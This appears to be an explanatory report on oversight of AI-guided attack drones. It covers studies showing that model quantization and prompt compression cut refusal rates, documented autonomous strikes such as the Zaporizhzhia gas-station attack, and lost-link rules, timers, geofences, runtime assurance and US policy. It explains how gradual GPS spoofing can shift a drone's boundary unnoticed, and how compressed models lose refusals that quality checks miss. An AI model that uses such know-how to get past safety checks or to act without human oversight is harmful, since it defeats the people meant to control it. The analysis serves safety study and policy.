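Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed versions of six models with the least compressed version of each. The tests covered text quality, refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and bias. In nine versions, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were among the study's eleven versions made with the compression methods AWQ and GPTQ. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score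 rose by 8, so a check of quality alone would have passed it. Measurements inside the models, including changes in their confidence, did not identify the dangerous versions.

AI judges scored these answers. A second judge agreed with the first on 90 percent of a large sample and cleared none of the nine. No model had more than about seven billion parameters.

Compression can make a model refuse less often or more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, registered the main tests in advance and ran them on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One test took 562 harmful requests, supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and checked whether the model continued it. According to an AI judge, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued the answer 18.0 percent of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2 percent. Based on Kaya's own labels,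 the increase was 19 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 6 to 33. The other test used 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of them before compression and 34.8 percent after. The compressed copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it was not better at spotting harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

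Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, had an average effect close to zero. Reversing every error reversed the direction of the change, and halving the errors roughly halved the change. The change therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding errors, which is why the number of bits does not predict it. Q4_K_M, a common format for running models on personal computers, also stores weights at roughly 4 bits, but it changed neither model's behaviour. It also never moved the judged refusal rate by more than 3 points in Kadadekar's study.

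A few changed answers prove little about how a copy of a model differs from its original, so comparing the two takes hundreds of prompts. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of requests, in both directions, while the overall rate stayed about the same.

Compression can weaken a model's refusals, and it can also make its answers more biased. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that after 3-bit compression, models gave biased answers to 6 to 21 percent of the questions they had previously answered without bias, and that standard quality measures did not detect the change.

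All of this evidence applies only indirectly to drones, because the researchers tested chat models on text. Compression may also have few refusals to remove. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite pictures.

Compressing the input can also weaken a model's refusals. Long prompts are slow to process on a small board, so developers have a reason to condense them. Some methods use a second network to turn the text into a shorter internal code. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) reports that one such method cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96 to 37 percent, while another cut Llama 2 7B's only from 97 to 86 percent. Both models still answered nearly all the safe requests, so a user with ordinary questions would have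 had no reason to notice the change.

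## What drones with onboard AI have done without a link

Most drones that can finish an attack without a link use the onboard computer only to steer toward a target that a person has picked. A few newer ones also use it to choose the target.

| Drone | What people decide | What the drone decides | Monitoring and intervention in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya with target lock | Which object to hit | How to reach it | Available until the link fails |
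| V2U without a modem | The mission plan and the kinds of object to attack | Apparently, which object to hit | None |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The gas station and the kinds of object to attack | Apparently, which object to hit there | None |
| Swedish demonstration, January 2026 | The area, the limits of the mission and the launch | Which vehicle to hit | Reportedly available throughout, but unused |

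The table leaves out update and revocation because they differ little between the combat drones. A crew can load a new model or remove the old one before launch, but an attack drone normally doesn't come back.

### Steering to a target that a person picked

Russia's Molniya is a small fixed-wing attack drone built from foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes its basic guidance, which lets it continue an attack if jamming cuts the signal. The operator finds a target in the camera picture and locks on to it. The onboard computer then follows the target as a moving object that stands out from its background, and keeps correcting the drone's course toward it.

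The tracking software doesn't classify the object the operator locks onto, so it would follow a bus just as it would a tank. The operator's judgement when locking on is the only check on what the drone hits. Once the link fails, nobody can watch the drone's approach or call off the strike.

This limited loss of override is now routine, because every mass-produced Molniya has the guidance. The drone originally cost about $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite connection costs about $5,000. The Lancet, an older Russian attack drone with similar capabilities, costs about $50,000. CSIS cites reports of roughly 2,200 Molniya-2 launches and 400 Lancet launches in September 2025. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost about $11 million, compared with about $20 million for the Lancets.

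Ukrainian crews get similar guidance from add-on modules. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, estimates that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It also says that crews often need only one or two drones per target, instead of eight or nine. The second claim adds little to the first, because if each drone succeeds with probability p, a crew needs 1/p drones per success on average, which is 5 to 10 at the old rates and fewer than 1.5 at the new ones.

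These rates come from a study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, not a controlled trial. Crews may have used the modules against easier targets, and they counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in 2024 with an order of 10,000, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year, so experience with them was still limited. The true improvement could be much smaller and still be worth the price of a module.

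Better guidance can also lengthen how long a drone flies with nobody able to intervene. CSIS reports that the range of Ukrainian target-recognition software, which identifies types of equipment, has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. At 25 metres per second, a drone that loses its link just after locking on to a target flies without human control for 12 seconds from 300 metres, 40 seconds from 1 km and 80 seconds from 2 km. In 40 seconds, a car at city speed can travel more than 500 metres and pull up beside the target.

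CSIS says that Ukrainian operators still decide whether to attack and can override the autonomous functions. But they need a link to do so, and crews buy autonomous guidance largely because they expect to lose the link.

### Choosing the target: the V2U

The V2U carries software for both finding and reaching targets. According to CSIS's study of Russia, the drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had a modem that could connect to a mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no external communication system.

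The parts are good evidence that nobody could monitor or command the later drones in flight. Rules for what a drone should do when it loses communications would not have helped, because a drone that never receives commands cannot detect that they have stopped. A reconnaissance version allows some monitoring after the flight. It carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute, so its crew can recover whatever it recorded.

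The parts also show that the drone could recognise objects. Its Jetson computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used vision network that finds objects in a picture and assigns each one to a category. CSIS writes that the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity from contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which seems inconsistent with running a network built to classify objects.

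It is harder to tell what the drone decided on a particular flight, because the same hardware can choose a target or handle only the final approach. On some V2U flights, a person had already picked the target and the AI handled only the approach, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

CSIS's most striking evidence of independent choice is an incident in May 2025. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But this happened before Ukraine recovered the versions without modems, so the drones may have had a working connection through which a person could have redirected them. CSIS also does not explain how anyone knew the original plan, which they would need to know to tell that the drones had abandoned it.

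The evidence for group flight is weaker still. Observers have seen six or seven V2Us fly in formation and regroup after air defences shot one down. CSIS suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this inference. Drones following the same stored route at short intervals would also look like a group, although this would not explain the regrouping.

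CSIS is more cautious about the Lancet. Its maker, ZALA Aero, credited Lancets with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the final manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot. The same doubt should apply to the V2U's behaviour in May 2025, when a human could still have been flying it.

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a one-off test about two years earlier. The drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If the account is true, the people who launched them made the important choice when they picked the area, and the software had to find targets but not distinguish soldiers from anyone else. The manufacturer has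 a commercial interest in the claim, which is hard to reconcile with CSIS's statement in March 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. CSIS's interviewees may not have known about the test or may have kept quiet about it.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 km from the front. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and most other accounts rely on that investigation.

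Ukrainian military officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, it chose the exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. But the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, according to DroneXL.

Wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. This makes it very unlikely that a pilot was steering, but it doesn't show that the drone chose its target, because an ordinary autopilot can fly to stored coordinates without a radio.

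A drone with such an autopilot would still have a reason to carry a Jetson, although DroneXL argues that it would have no use for one. The investigators also found terrain images on the module, and comparing those with the camera picture would let the drone navigate without satellites.

The strongest evidence is therefore the code on the module, which Russia had not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they could read which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. If they described the code correctly, the drone had software for choosing a target. The code would still not show which object, if any, the drone had selected when it hit the wall.

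Outsiders can check only part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones that had not exploded, and NVIDIA confirmed from photographs that their computers were Jetson Orin modules, but this does not identify the software on them. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of that drone's code depends on officials of a country at war with its makers.

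Some of the evidence predates the deaths. On July 3, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov described a Molniya drone that had hit a Ukrainian facility and carried only a camera and an onboard computer, with no control antenna. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported the same day that many such drones were flying over the city. Beskrestnov advises Ukraine's defence minister, so he is not an independent witness, but he described the drone before anyone was trying to explain these three deaths. Self-targeting remains the most likely explanation, but it is not proven.

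Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, also limits the claim to deaths inflicted by Russia. That limit matters because of the reported test near Bakhmut. CSIS's study of Russia had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the wounded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says nobody had reported deaths from Russia's earlier tests.

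The three people seem to have died because the drone failed to avoid a building, not because a model mistook them for something else. With a working video link, a pilot might have steered around the building, or seen the people and turned away. A Russian pilot might not have turned away, though, since the mission was to attack a gas station in a city. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on gas stations in the 24 days to July 27, with four people killed, presumably including the three in this strike. Nobody has published how many of the 54 drones chose their own targets, so the count can't show whether those drones were more dangerous than piloted ones.

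After launch, the Russian crew could not monitor the drone or intervene. The city's air-defence commander, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, believes that Russia is looking for the system's mistakes to fix them. Russia's engineers must get most of their information from elsewhere, because the drones send nothing back. Ukrainian investigators have the wreckage and can read the code, so they may know more than the crew about why an individual drone missed. They might not have been able to read the code if Russia had encrypted it, as Ukraine does with its own onboard software to stop Russia from copying it.

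Drones operating without a link are also harder to detect. Zakharchenko warns that they may evade conventional detection systems, many of which rely on picking up radio signals. People on the ground may therefore get less warning.

### The demonstration in Sweden

In January 2026, a drone flying over a snow-covered test range in Sweden detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. The drone came from ALMA, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors's project to build cheap autonomous attack drones. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the AI.

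The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) says that the drones "require no human input and zero external comms". Both claims are wrong about the test it covered. People set the limits of the mission and pressed the button that started it. A pilot stood by but did not need to take over, and the connection stayed up throughout, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (roughly, "Without human intervention", 2026), which relays *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). Amir's full headline adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

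The headline may be accurate about the software, which ran on board and did not need the link to select a target. But the crew could still monitor the drone, and the pilot could presumably have intervened at any point, so the test is not direct evidence of what would have happened under jamming.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) encourages the same misreading. The article opens with a drone "deep in the Swedish arctic" that has no operator, network connection or GPS. The test took place in Karlskoga, about 800 km south of the Arctic Circle. The article later lists GPS drift among the sources of error, so the drone probably did use GPS. It also says the drone shares detections with the ground whenever a radio link is available. Scaleout's narrower claim about the test itself is that no operator was in the loop "during target pursuit".

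Other details do not match the press accounts. Scaleout names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and lists the target types as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, with no engineering vehicle. It may be describing another flight, or the engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of the three. BAE's press release about the event did not mention the hit. Little information about the test is public, though it attracted much attention eight months later.

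Still, the accounts agree on the main point, that the software compared several objects and chose one without an operator's help. It had at least as much choice as the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia apparently had, but the Swedish crew kept a working link and a pilot. A drone can therefore choose its own target while people can still stop it, although a pilot who sees it turn toward the wrong vehicle may have only seconds to react.

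### Would such weapons spare more civilians?

The Red Cross and human rights groups oppose AI weapons that attack without a human in the loop. In Kramer's summary, they object that these weapons in effect leave a machine to interpret the law of war when it decides what is a legitimate target. Some experts reply that future weapons should be required to carry AI. They argue that an artillery shell or unguided bomb falls without any information about what it will hit, whereas a drone with a camera can make a decision before it strikes, even if it is sometimes wrong.

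The objection compares the autonomous drone with one that a person controls, while the reply compares it with a shell. Both could be right, because a self-targeting drone might kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage but more than a careful pilot with a good video link. The reply is stronger in a contested environment, where that pilot may not be available. But commanders could also use cheap autonomous drones for attacks they would not otherwise have made, and the drones would then add to the harm even if each one did less damage than a shell.

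The Zaporizhzhia case is weak evidence for the Red Cross's version of the objection. Nothing in the published account suggests that the drone's software tried to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. People had already sent it to a gas station and trained it to recognise propane tanks, which local officials describe as civilian targets. Restoring the link would have returned control to the side that chose those targets. The case supports the narrower worry that nobody could change the decision when the drone went off course near people.

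A weapon that reliably recognises propane tanks is more precise, but this protects civilians only if the tanks are a lawful target and nobody is standing nearby. The Ukrainian success rates are limited in a similar way, because they measure how often drones reach the targets that people chose, not how often those choices were right.

Letting a drone select its own targets is easier to justify when the targets are distinctive. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters by itself, as InternetUA notes. A radar can be detected by its signal, and one whose signal matches a known air-defence system is usually military. Military vehicles are harder to identify by camera, because army and civilian trucks can look alike and soldiers sometimes use civilian vehicles.

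The reply also depends on the drone's ability to hold its fire. Scaleout's software stores a confidence score for its last sighting and can use this to decide whether to keep pursuing the target. The score helps show whether the target is still there but not who else is nearby, and the exercise took place on a military range. To compare such drones with pilots or artillery, researchers would need to know how many civilians each harmed per attack in similar places and how many attacks each called off. No public account of these drones provides those figures.

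## Built-in rules that act when commands stop arriving

Designers can't foresee everything that will happen after a drone loses its link, but they can program its onboard computer beforehand with rules for how to respond.

| Rule | Inputs | Trigger | Action | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-link behaviour | Time since the last valid message, position, battery level | Messages stop | Hold, return, land or continue | An enemy triggers it by jamming |
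| Mission timer | A clock | A set time passes after launch or after the last message | End the mission | The time is too short for ordinary outages or too long to prevent harm |
| Geographic limit | Estimated position, a stored boundary | The estimate reaches the boundary | Turn back, land or disarm | The estimate is wrong |
| Runtime assurance | Sensor readings, a model of how the machine moves | A safety limit is near | A simple controller takes over | The limit doesn't describe the real danger |

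A drone built without a radio, like the later V2Us, has no use for lost-link behaviour, but it can still have a boundary, a simple backup controller and a timer that starts at launch.

### Hold, return, land or continue

A control station typically sends short messages many times a second, even when the pilot isn't touching the controls. The onboard computer measures the time since the last valid message and treats the link as lost once that time passes a threshold.

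A drone that holds will hover or circle where it is. This works well if the interruption is brief, but near a jammer it may drain the battery without restoring the link. In the earlier example, a 10-watt jammer blocked commands to a drone 1 km away but not to one 3 km away. A drone hovering at 1 km would stay cut off for as long as the jammer was on, while one that turned back at 25 metres per second would regain its commands after about 80 seconds.

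Returning home often restores human control, but it depends on navigation, which the enemy may also be jamming. If the drone took off from a ship, the stored home position may be out of date because the ship has moved. A drone that flies straight home can also lead the enemy to its crew.

Landing needs the least navigation, but the drone might come down on a busy road or in enemy territory. If the drone continues its mission, operators can't intervene until the link returns. Designers often chain these actions, so that a drone hovers briefly, climbs above nearby obstacles, flies home and lands early if the battery runs low. Spacecraft have a safe mode, which is similar to the hold.

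These rules can fail even when nobody is attacking the link. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its software should have sent it back to base, but it flew about 37 km toward Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. Operators then regained the link from another control station and brought it home. The Navy blamed a software fault, which is especially dangerous in a lost-link routine because the routine runs only when nobody can correct it.

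In September 2009, an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan stopped responding to its operators and headed for the country's northern border. When they could not regain control in time, a US Air Force fighter hit it with a missile that disabled its engine. The link came back before the Reaper reached the ground, and its crew steered it into a mountain. The Air Force could intervene without a link because it knew where the aircraft was and had a fighter nearby. A similar interception is unlikely for a $300 foam drone that transmits nothing.

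### How long to wait

Radio links often drop out for ordinary reasons, such as a hill in the way or a turn that points the antenna in the wrong direction. A drone that turned back every time would rarely finish a mission, so designers let it continue until a timer runs out.

Suppose the lengths of outages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* seconds. The probability that an outage outlasts a timer of *t* seconds is then:

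P(outage > t) = e^(−t/m)

If outages last 20 seconds on average, a 60-second timer trips in e^(−3), or about 5 percent, of them. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 1.5 km before the timer trips. The table compares other settings and gives results for missions with ten independent outages each.

| Timer | Outages that trip it | Missions aborted | Distance before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
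| 20 s | 37% | 99% | 0.5 km |
| 30 s | 22% | 92% | 0.75 km |
| 60 s | 5% | 40% | 1.5 km |
| 90 s | 1.1% | 11% | 2.25 km |
| 120 s | 0.25% | 2% | 3 km |

A timer that seems long enough for one outage can therefore still abort a mission with many. To abort only 5 percent of these missions, the designers would have to set the timer at about 105 seconds and accept up to 2.6 km of unsupervised flight during each outage.

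The 60-second timer makes little difference in ordinary outages, reducing the average distance the drone flies per outage only from 500 m to 475 m. It is useful because it limits how far the drone flies during rare long outages.

Under the exponential assumption, an outage will last another 20 seconds on average, however long it has already lasted, so a drone that gives up after a minute would typically have regained its link soon afterward. But if one outage in ten comes from a jammer that stays on, and the other nine follow the same distribution, the chance that a jammer is responsible rises from 10 percent at the start to 23 percent after 20 seconds of silence and 69 percent after 60 seconds, which makes a long silence decent evidence that waiting won't help.

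Designers also have to choose what resets the timer. If any valid message resets it, a link that delivers one short message every 50 seconds will keep a 60-second timer from tripping, although nobody could steer a drone over such a link. A stricter rule could require several seconds of steady contact or a deliberate confirmation from the operator. Some proposals for controlling AI models similarly make permission to run expire unless someone renews it.

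Such rules date back at least to the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines, which banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War had kept sinking ships after the fighting ended. The treaty also required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they had missed. The rule for anchored mines works as a crude geographic limit, since a moored mine stays where its owner put it.

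An hour was a fairly tight limit for a drifting mine, which moves 1.8 km in that time at half a metre per second. A drone at 25 metres per second could cover 90 km. A mine is also easier to make harmless, because it just floats once it can't explode, while a disarmed drone could still cause harm when it comes down.

### When the enemy controls the trigger

If a drone goes home whenever its link fails, an enemy can send it home by jamming the link. If it continues, its crew can't call it off. Changing how long the drone waits before turning back doesn't remove this problem, because an enemy who knows that it waits 60 seconds can jam for 61. Keeping the wait time secret helps only for a while, since the enemy can jam a few drones and watch what they do.

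Armies at war tend to favor letting drones continue an attack after losing contact, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a force launches 1,000 attack drones and the enemy jams 700 of them on the way. In 2 percent of the jammed attacks, a crew with a working link would have later seen a reason to call off the strike. If the jammed drones go home, the force loses 700 attacks, only 14 of which it would have canceled. If they continue, it keeps the 686 attacks it wanted but also carries out the 14 it would have canceled.

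A commander may find that choice easy, but the people near those 14 targets would not. The answer also depends on the setting. In a peacetime test over Maryland, jamming is rare, so going home has almost no downside. A robot carrying a wounded soldier does little harm by continuing toward the hospital without a signal.

Much of the difficulty comes from treating "continue" as a single choice, when designers can let a drone keep flying after it loses its link but restrict what it may do. Corbett's reconnaissance drone keeps searching when jammed but leaves any attack until its crew is back in contact. An armed drone could finish an attack on a target its operator has already picked but be unable to choose another. Jamming would then prevent attacks on new targets but wouldn't stop the one already under way. The crew couldn't call off that attack either, so the compromise works best when the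 strike comes soon after the operator picks the target.

A timer that starts at launch ends the mission at the same moment whether or not anyone is in contact with the drone, so jamming can't change when the mission ends. But the timer must allow for the slowest plausible flight. If a trip to the target takes 10 minutes in still air and 15 against the wind, the timer must run for at least 15 minutes. On a calm day, a drone that misses its target would then have five minutes left to fly another 7.5 km.

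### Boundaries and false positions

A geographic limit also works without a link. The crew stores a boundary on the drone before launch, and the onboard computer keeps comparing it with the drone's estimated position. An enemy who can falsify that estimate can shift where the limit takes effect.

Suppose a drone flying east must turn back at a line 10 km from its launch point. A spoofer makes its receiver report a position 3 km west of the true one. When the drone is at 10 km, it calculates that it is at 7 km and keeps flying. It turns back only at 13 km, 3 km past the line. If the spoofer shifts the position 3 km east instead, the drone turns back at 7 km. The same attack can therefore make a drone leave its permitted area or keep it from reaching a target inside.

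A sudden 3 km jump is easy to detect, because no drone moves that fast. A careful spoofer would start from the true position and add a small error each second. At 5 metres per second, the error reaches 3 km in ten minutes, and at any moment it looks much like the effect of wind. In 2013, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas used gradually shifting GPS signals to steer a yacht off course without setting off an alarm on the bridge.

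Inertial sensors, which measure the drone's acceleration and turning, let it check its satellite position. They can't be spoofed by radio, but their errors build up. A constant error of *a* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, that is 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Cheap inertial sensors therefore detect a sudden jump in the satellite position much better than a slow drift. If the drone instead compares its camera picture with stored terrain images, as the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia may have done, errors don't build up with time, but the method works poorly over water, snow or fog.

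A jammed GPS receiver reports no position, so the designers have to decide how the drone should apply the boundary without one. They can make the drone stop, which lets a cheap GPS jammer defeat it, or let it continue on its inertial estimate. If it continues, a sensible design shrinks the permitted area as the estimate gets worse. After ten minutes on the sensors described above, the drone would turn back at least 1.8 km before the boundary.

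### A simple controller that watches a complex one

Unlike lost-link behaviours and timers, which act whether or not the machine is doing anything dangerous, runtime assurance acts when the machine approaches a specific danger. This makes it the most natural check on an AI model that nobody can fully verify.

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the best-known design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well but may contain mistakes, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and decision logic that chooses between them. The complex controller normally flies the machine. The decision logic keeps checking whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from its current state, and hands control to it before the machine reaches a state where it couldn't.

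For a drone approaching a wall, the check is a short calculation. Let *v* be its speed, *τ* the delay before it starts to brake and *a* its deceleration. The simple controller can stop in time only if the distance to the wall, *d*, satisfies:

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

At 25 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 67.5 metres to stop. The AI can fly the drone without restriction until it is that far from the wall, and then the simple controller brakes. At 10 metres per second, 12 metres is enough. The decision to brake doesn't depend on why the AI is flying toward the wall, so engineers can replace the AI without proving this check again, as long as the aircraft handles the same way.

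The most widely used system similar to this design has been installed on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the human pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, which is good evidence that a simple automatic rule can take over safely in a real emergency.

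The evidence for AI controllers is newer and comes from tests. In 2022, Cofer and colleagues reported on a flight test of runtime assurance with a neural network for collision avoidance. In 2022 and 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in mock dogfights with a crewed fighter. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which would have been very hard if each version had needed full certification. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take the controls, but a drone out of contact has no such pilot, so its simple controller has to be good enough to finish the flight or end it safely.

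A lost link doesn't trigger runtime assurance, so an enemy can't set it off just by jamming commands. Spoofing can still mislead it, particularly if both controllers rely on the same receiver. If its margins are too cautious, the simple controller keeps interrupting a flight that was going well.

The more serious limit is that engineers have to express the danger in terms the simple controller can measure. Distance to a wall is easy to measure, but a rule against attacking civilians is hard to check because it requires recognising them, the difficult task that the designers gave to the neural network. A second network could check the first, but nobody could verify the second one either. With a good map or a working distance sensor, runtime assurance might have kept the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia from hitting an apartment building, but it would not have blocked the decision to attack a gas station.

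### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on autonomous weapons. Its original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), contained an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons that were part of uncrewed platforms. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. If communications were degraded or lost, they could not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. They could still finish an attack on a target chosen earlier, so the rule was close to the compromise described above.

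The replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such sentence. It requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Without a link, it can only end the attack. But losing the link does not by itself trigger this requirement, so a jammed drone that is still within those limits may continue.

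The directive counts jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But it defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Dropping the 2012 sentence probably changed less than it appears to. Under that sentence, weapons that choose new targets after losing contact could not skip a special review by senior officials, but they were not banned. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon skips the review only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously. A drone built to choose its own targets when jammed would have such a mode, so it would normally need senior approval under either version.

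In 2012, the developer had to show that the weapon could not choose new targets once communications failed. The 2023 test depends instead on how the department intends to use the weapon, which is harder for outsiders to check and easier to change during a war.

The 2023 version also widened an exemption for defensive weapons that choose targets under an operator's supervision. The older exemption covered crewed bases and vehicles, where a supervisor would often be close by. The newer one also covers networked weapons away from the base they protect, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. These weapons may attack only equipment, and operators must be able to stop them before they cause unacceptable damage. Operators need a communications link to stop a distant weapon, and the directive has no separate rule for what the weapon should do if that link fails.

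Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the new geographic limit but criticised the removal of several references to "control". The 2012 text, for example, called for protection against losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. The 2023 text instead refers in several places to unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon's operation. This change may be an improvement, because someone who jams a drone interferes with it without gaining control of it.

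Neither version of the directive bans any type of autonomous weapon outright, as an article in War on the Rocks emphasises, so the senior review matters a great deal. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The directive does not apply to mines or to munitions that an operator guides manually by wire, which would presumably include fibre-optic attack drones.

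On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. On July 24, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) was still calling for an update. The deadline was September 3, and any revised directive would replace the 2023 wording.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon in June that a rushed update could weaken existing safeguards, including geographic limits and the ability to end an attack. He was also concerned that adversaries might manipulate an American weapon to cause an accident, since an allied country that suffered civilian deaths might close its bases to US forces. An adversary could, for example, spoof a drone into crossing its geographic limit and then deny involvement.

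The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires military AI to be controllable. It defines this as being able to see how a system is working and what results it has, and to take "corrective action" when necessary. This closely matches monitoring and intervention, and a crew can do neither while its drone is flying without a link. But the definition does not specify who or what must take the corrective action, so a drone that nobody can reach could still qualify as controllable if onboard rules count.

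## Testing a fixed model before it is sent out

A simple backup controller can keep a drone from hitting a wall, but it can't tell whether the vision network has mistaken a bus for an army truck. The crew can't tell either once the link fails, so they have to rely on the evidence that testers gathered before launch for mistakes of that kind.

Suppose the network picks a wrong target in 1 attack in 100, and a pilot watching by video catches nine in ten of those mistakes. With the pilot's help, 1 attack in 1,000 goes wrong. If the enemy jams the link, the rate returns to 1 in 100, although the network hasn't changed. To make the jammed drone as safe as the supervised one, the developers would need a network that makes a tenth as many mistakes, and testers would need about ten times as many trials to show that it does.

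### From operating conditions to a locked version

Testing starts with a description of the conditions the model is supposed to work in, which aviation engineers call its operational design domain. For a drone that looks for trucks, this might specify daylight, altitudes of 50 to 200 metres, one type of camera and no snow on the ground.

The developers then collect and label pictures from across that range. They train the network on most of them, use a second portion to compare versions, and set aside a third portion for the final test. Consecutive video frames look almost identical, so if one goes into training and the next into the test, the test partly measures what the network has memorized. Keeping all the pictures from one flight or place in the same portion avoids this. The test pictures also become less useful with repeated use, because a team that tries fifty versions on them and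 keeps the best has probably chosen one that happens to suit those pictures.

Simulation lets testers repeat rare or dangerous situations cheaply, but it includes only what its designers thought of. Butler and colleagues warn that software for coordinating a fleet may work in simulation and then make real vehicles oscillate or deadlock. Testers also need field trials, partly to check the simulator. If a drone fails 2 percent of simulated approaches and 8 percent of real ones, the simulator can't replace real flights.

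Finally, someone approves an exact version and locks it. The approved version has to specify the onboard computer, since Michelson and colleagues found that identical model files gave different answers on two machines. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approach that Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, developers must document how they convert the trained model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion didn't make it worse. If they later change the computer, they must work out which parts of the assessment to repeat.

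Testers of ordinary software normally measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that no test has run may contain mistakes. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because every input passes through all the neurons to some degree, so a single picture can achieve 100 percent coverage. Testers have to judge the network mainly by how often its outputs are correct.

### How many clean trials it takes

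If a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough trials to push that probability down to 5 percent:

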